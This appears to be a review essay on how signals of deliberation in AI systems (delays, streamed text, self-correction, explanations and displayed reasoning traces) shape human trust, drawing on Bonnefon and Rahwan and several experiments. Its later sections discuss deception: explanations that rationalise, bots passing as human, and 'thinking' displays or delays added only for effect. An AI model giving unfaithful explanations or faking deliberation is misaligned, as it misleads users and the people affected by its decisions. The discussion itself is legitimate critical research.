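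Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing. Fewer suspected a technical problem, mostly after the longest waits. Bonnefon and Rahwan predicted roughly this range of interpretations, although a 20-second delay evidently did not look like a breakdown to most people. The delays that hurt StatCast in Study 7 were only 11 to 13 seconds. People may allow a chatbot more time than a forecasting program, or may think the chatbot's work is harder. Tan and colleagues did not ask participants how difficult they thought the tasks were for a machine, so either explanation is possible.

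The result for trust matters more to the article, which treats signals of Slow Thinking as a way to influence trust. In this experiment, people could see an answer as more thoughtful without trusting it more. Average trust was already fairly high, between 5.80 and 6.19, which left limited room for improvement.

### Watching an answer appear

A chatbot usually streams its answer, showing the text as the model writes it, which gives the user a second cue besides the length of the wait. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied the two cues partly separately on compar:IA, a site run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models side by side and can vote for the better one.

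In March 2026 the site began reusing answers to save money. If a model had already answered the same prompt, the site randomly either had it write a fresh answer or replayed a stored one. The programmers meant the stored text to appear gradually, but a bug cut the pauses short. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes (votes that picked a winner) in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when visitors watched them being written and 29% when they were replayed all at once. Chance had not always determined which form visitors saw, but the random draw gave a similar result. Among answers to the same prompt, a replay lowered the chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. Voters were also more likely to call a replayed answer superficial or incorrect and less likely to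 call it complete, even when the words were identical.

Chen and colleagues studied waiting by using the delays that occur when a provider is busy, which slow all of a model's answers, whatever the question. Every answer was newly generated and visitors watched both being written, but some took longer than usual for their length. Visitors gave the slower answers no detectable credit, with the estimated effect of doubling the time ranging from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. But each doubling made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%.

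Elapsed time, or how long the user waits, is thus a different cue from visible unfolding, or what the user sees during the wait. Tan and colleagues lengthened the blank part of the wait without changing the unfolding, while a busy provider lengthens the whole process without hiding the text. A replay removes nearly all of the unfolding. Buell and Norton (2011), whose experiments Chen and colleagues describe, had already found something similar on simulated travel and dating websites. People valued the service more if they watched a display of the search while they waited, but with the display, waits of 10 to 60 seconds did not increase that value further.

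The separation on compar:IA is incomplete, because a replay also removes about four seconds of waiting. In principle, people might give credit for the first few seconds of waiting and none after that. Tan's ratings of thoughtfulness would fit this pattern, since they rose between 2 and 9 seconds and then levelled off.

Chen and colleagues also cannot tell why unfolding helps. Visitors may think an answer took more work when they watch it being written, and so judge the machine's effort much as Kruger's participants judged the painter's. But text that appears at a readable pace may also be easier to follow, while people may skim a block that appears all at once. Both explanations predict that the replay will do worse, and that extra time will add nothing once the text is unfolding. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2025), which Chen and colleagues cite, people rated text highest for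 quality and found the speed most comfortable when the text appeared slightly faster than they could read.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could show why people prefer text that unfolds gradually. Everyone would read the same answer, but some would see it appear at a readable pace and others would see most of it appear in a final burst. Half the readers would also learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If that information weakened the preference, people had been crediting the machine with effort, as one would expect from Bonnefon and Rahwan's account of metacognitive cues. If the preference remained, it would have more to do with reading than with beliefs about how machines think.

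## Self-correction, explanation and the risk of deception

Bonnefon and Rahwan write that openly correcting one's own mistakes or biases is a sign of Slow Thinking, as are time and effort. They think it could matter most where machines help to decide who gets a loan, a kidney or parole. In such cases, they write, the machine usually Thinks Fast and humans Think Slow. People sometimes do the slow part in advance, for instance by considering whom a driverless car should protect when it has only a split second to react, and sometimes afterwards, when somebody discovers that a system treats one group unfairly and tries to fix it. Bonnefon and Rahwan ask what would change if the machine did some of this slow work itself.

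### A machine that reports its own bias

Bonnefon and Rahwan imagine a machine that helps a judge decide which defendants get parole. After a few months, it tells her that it has found a racial bias in its recommendations and will try to be more lenient to black defendants. They don't know whether she would then trust it more or less. They also want to know whether people think that finding and correcting ethical lapses is a job for Slow Thinking, and whether they think so equally for humans and machines.

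The best reason to expect less trust comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies, people chose whether to bet on the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human, who in most studies was the participant. In the first study, 361 people predicted how well business students had done. Before choosing, different groups saw how the model performed on 15 students, how they performed themselves, both or neither. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to bet on it, but seeing the human make larger mistakes did not make people less likely to bet on the human. Across the five studies, the model did better than the human for 83% of the people who saw both perform, yet people who saw both were still among the least likely to choose the model.

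Trust may recover if people can correct the machine themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told 288 people that a model for predicting test scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second study, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. Even when people could move forecasts by only 2 percentiles, 68% chose the model, compared with 47% when they could not change them. In an earlier draft, the researchers reported that people who could adjust the model lost less confidence in it after learning how far off it had been, but the abstract of the final version no longer mentions greater tolerance of errors.

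In these experiments the user makes the change, whereas in the parole example the machine does. Bonnefon and Rahwan point out that nobody knew whether a machine's promise to fix itself would work as well. It may not, because Dietvorst and colleagues note that people tend to think humans are better than algorithms at learning from mistakes. A judge who shares this belief might accept the bad news but doubt the promise. A design closer to the experiments would have the machine propose a correction and let her approve or change it.

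Evidence of improvement seems to build trust better than a promise to improve. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on machines that apologise, reports that no strategy that researchers tried, including apology, fully restored trust when a system repeatedly failed to improve. According to a summary by The Living Library, Taly Reich, Alex Kaju and Sam Maglio found that people trust an algorithm more when they clearly see that it can learn from its mistakes. People might therefore trust the parole machine more if it came with a comparison of its advice on similar black and white defendants before and after the change.

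It may also matter who reveals the error. For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk to Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a web page, an expert chatbot or Drew itself corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when the expert chatbot made the correction and 4.76 when the web page did.

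Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage the chatbot's credibility. But they had no group in which Drew made no mistake, so their result shows only that self-correction is better than correction by someone else. The parole machine's bias might also never be discovered, and the work on algorithm aversion suggests that this would preserve the most trust. If so, a company selling such machines would have little commercial reason to make them report their own faults.

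None of these experiments involved a judge, or a bias that had already affected people's freedom. The closest evidence on bias comes from *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which studied chatbot apologies. When the fault was a biased answer, 40% of the coded reactions described the error as minor and 19% as major, but a biased chatbot answer doesn't keep anyone in prison. The judge would also have to separate the machine's openness from its accuracy, which a single trust rating combines. The machine's report of its bias might reasonably make her think it is more open about its faults, but gives her no grounds to think its new advice is accurate, because the machine could have misjudged the size of the bias or overcorrected.

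### Explanations as a signal of Slow Thinking

Bonnefon and Rahwan discuss the problem of deception mainly in relation to explanations. A machine that gives reasons appears to Think Slow, and many researchers argue that people would trust it more. A designer who adds an explanation to gain trust is therefore using a sign of Slow Thinking.

Looking slow need not be deceptive. If the explanation plainly describes what led to the recommendation, looking slow may just be a side effect of transparency. But this requires a machine whose workings can be explained simply, and Bonnefon and Rahwan think such machines are increasingly rare. For most other machines, an explanation only approximates the computation, and its designer has to balance accuracy against simplicity and persuasiveness. Bonnefon and Rahwan compare the result to an infographic, which the data constrain but which someone also selected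 because it made the point well.

They then describe two cases. In the first, two explanations have the same fidelity, but a known cognitive bias makes one less convincing. Suppose a bank's machine recommends refusing a loan. It could report that 20 out of 100 similar applicants fail to repay, or that 80 out of 100 repay. Both contain the same information, but the first probably makes the refusal sound more reasonable. Bonnefon and Rahwan say it would seem best to show the more convincing version, since there is little point in showing people an explanation they are irrationally biased against.

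In the second case, a slightly less faithful explanation is far more convincing. Suppose the refusal resulted from small contributions by dozens of variables. A list of the 15 largest would correctly predict the machine's decision for 95 out of 100 similar applicants. The sentence "You missed a payment last spring" would correctly predict it for 90, but far more people would find it convincing because it names a single cause. Bonnefon and Rahwan ask whether the designer should replace the more faithful explanation with the more convincing one.

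The harm from this seemingly small difference in fidelity depends on what people do with the explanation. It matters little to an applicant who only wants to know roughly why the bank refused, but much more to one who spends a year paying every bill on time and is refused again because of the other variables.

The first case can also harm users. Fidelity measures whether an explanation matches the machine's computation, but that computation can produce the wrong answer. A more convincing explanation makes people more likely to accept the machine's advice, whether it is good or bad. Choosing the more convincing explanation therefore helps users only if the machine is usually right or if users can still tell when it is wrong.

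### What users have reason to expect

Bonnefon and Rahwan think that choosing the less faithful explanation would be deceptive if users had reason to expect the most faithful one. It would be less deceptive if the designer had warned them that the machine may sometimes rationalise, by giving a plausible justification instead of the actual basis for its conclusion. The comparison with infographics fits this view, because a simplified chart would deceive readers if its publisher called it the complete data, but not if they knew it was simplified.

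Whether a warning passes the test depends on how specific it is. "Explanations may be simplified" gives the loan applicant a reason to expect less, but she still wouldn't know whether her missed payment mattered much. The warning could also protect the bank without changing what she believes, if she never reads it or forgets it by the time she sees the explanation. A better warning would appear with each explanation and offer the more faithful version to anyone who wants it.

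Bonnefon and Rahwan suspect that such an admission might not reduce trust much. People often use slow thinking to rationalise what they already believe, so they may expect and tolerate some rationalising from machines that seem to think like them. People also sometimes accept nudges towards decisions that serve their goals, even when the nudges could count as manipulation. They might therefore let machines be slightly manipulative if this proved beneficial.

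For this last point they cite an experiment they both co-authored. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. About half played with a human and half with a bot that learned as it played. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled others, so 160 people played with a bot they believed was human.

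Participants cooperated in 46% of decisions with bots and 41% with humans. But they cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot, and disclosure reduced cooperation with the bots by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel their advantage. The researchers told an extra group of 190 people that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human. The added information made essentially no difference.

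The experiment shows that deception can bring a benefit, at least in this game. It doesn't show that people accept being deceived, because cooperating with a partner you think is human doesn't mean agreeing that bots may pretend to be human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with the machines must decide whether to allow this. They argue that people can't decide case by case, because asking permission to hide that a partner is a machine would reveal it, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance.

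Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues mention orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen as a precedent, but the jurors can see the screen and know what it hides. Nature Middle East (2019) reported Mittelstadt's hope that society would instead "default to a right to know" in most situations, or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

Surveys showing that most people tolerate rationalisation wouldn't be enough to justify designers in using it. People's tolerance helps justify a practice when they understand what they are agreeing to and bear the consequences themselves. Users who think "simplified" means "shorter but accurate" have not agreed to a false account. In the parole example, the judge reads the explanation while the defendant stays in prison or goes free, so her tolerance of a convincing rationalisation can't count as his consent. Bonnefon and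 Rahwan predict what people might accept but leave open whether designers should be allowed to use rationalisation.

Rationalisation avoids one difficulty that arises with hidden bots, because a designer can show a simple explanation first and a more faithful one on request without making the first less useful. There is therefore much less need for a general policy of deception.

### Reasoning on display

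A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, known as a trace, before it answers, whereas people often rationalise their answers afterwards. Writing the trace first does not guarantee fidelity, because the trace can still omit what mattered most. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, cite earlier work in which a large share of language models' explanations did not fit the models' own outputs. Even a good fit would not establish fidelity, because an invented reason can also support an answer. A stronger test is to change a step in the trace and see whether the answer changes.

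Products often make a further selection from a model's reasoning before showing it to users. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, note that popular chatbots show abbreviated versions of their reasoning, and used such a version in their own experiment. In it, 752 people acted as hiring managers and judged each candidate first without help, then again after seeing a recommendation from the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw only the message "AI is thinking", while the others saw brief or extensive reasoning.

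For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also received a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other ratings. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra human information | Accuracy gain with the extra information |
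|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

Participants in every group relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did, but those who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less. Their accuracy also improved less from their extra knowledge. This smaller gain may partly reflect higher initial accuracy, since Chen, Gao and Liang report that seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when participants and the AI had the same information. The reasoning also appeared word by word, so its content may not explain the whole effect. Agreement with the AI was almost the same for brief and extensive reasoning.

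Participants knew exactly what the AI was missing, but seeing its reasoning still made them more likely to agree with it. This suggests that disclosure is not enough to make persuasive explanations safe. A vague warning that the AI sometimes rationalises would probably protect people less.

Careful reading doesn't offer much protection either. Park and colleagues showed 800 people a model's judgement of a moral scenario and its reasoning, which in some cases contained inserted errors. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% of participants reported an error, but only 39% did when it left out an important step. About 16% reported an error when there was none. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors but didn't increase their trust in the system. Simplified explanations can also be expected to leave things out, and users who can't see the computation have even less chance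 of noticing what is missing.

In some displays, the "thinking" plays no part in producing the answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. For two of the three groups, the chatbot showed a statement of its values for five seconds before giving advice, such as an aim to offer a safe and supportive environment or guidance based on evidence. The researchers generated these statements separately and used the same instructions for the advice in all three groups.

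Participants who saw the emotionally supportive statements rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 among those who saw no statements. The statements about expertise raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6, but not ratings of competence. One participant in the supportive group felt that the chatbot was "deliberating my circumstances and took time to answer me mindfully". Others found the statements fake or patronising. The five-second wait may have contributed to the higher ratings, because only the groups that saw statements had it. But those two groups also differed from each other in their ratings of emotional responsiveness.

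This comes closer to deception than the simplified loan explanation, which at least names something that contributed to the decision. These statements describe intentions that the researchers added for effect. Bonnefon and Rahwan's test is based on what users have reason to expect, and most would reasonably expect a panel labelled "thinking" to have something to do with the answer.

The same test separates different kinds of artificial delay. Chen, Gao and Liang disabled the decision buttons for five seconds and showed participants a countdown. The pause was meant to prevent hasty choices, and it implied nothing about the machine. A chatbot that delays a finished answer to look thoughtful encourages a false belief about how it produced the answer, even if the delay makes the user like the answer more. Telling users the reason for the delay would remove the deception, but it might also remove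 the benefit.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. It has no specific rule about simulated deliberation. Article 5 bans deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An ordinary chatbot's artificial pause would rarely do this.
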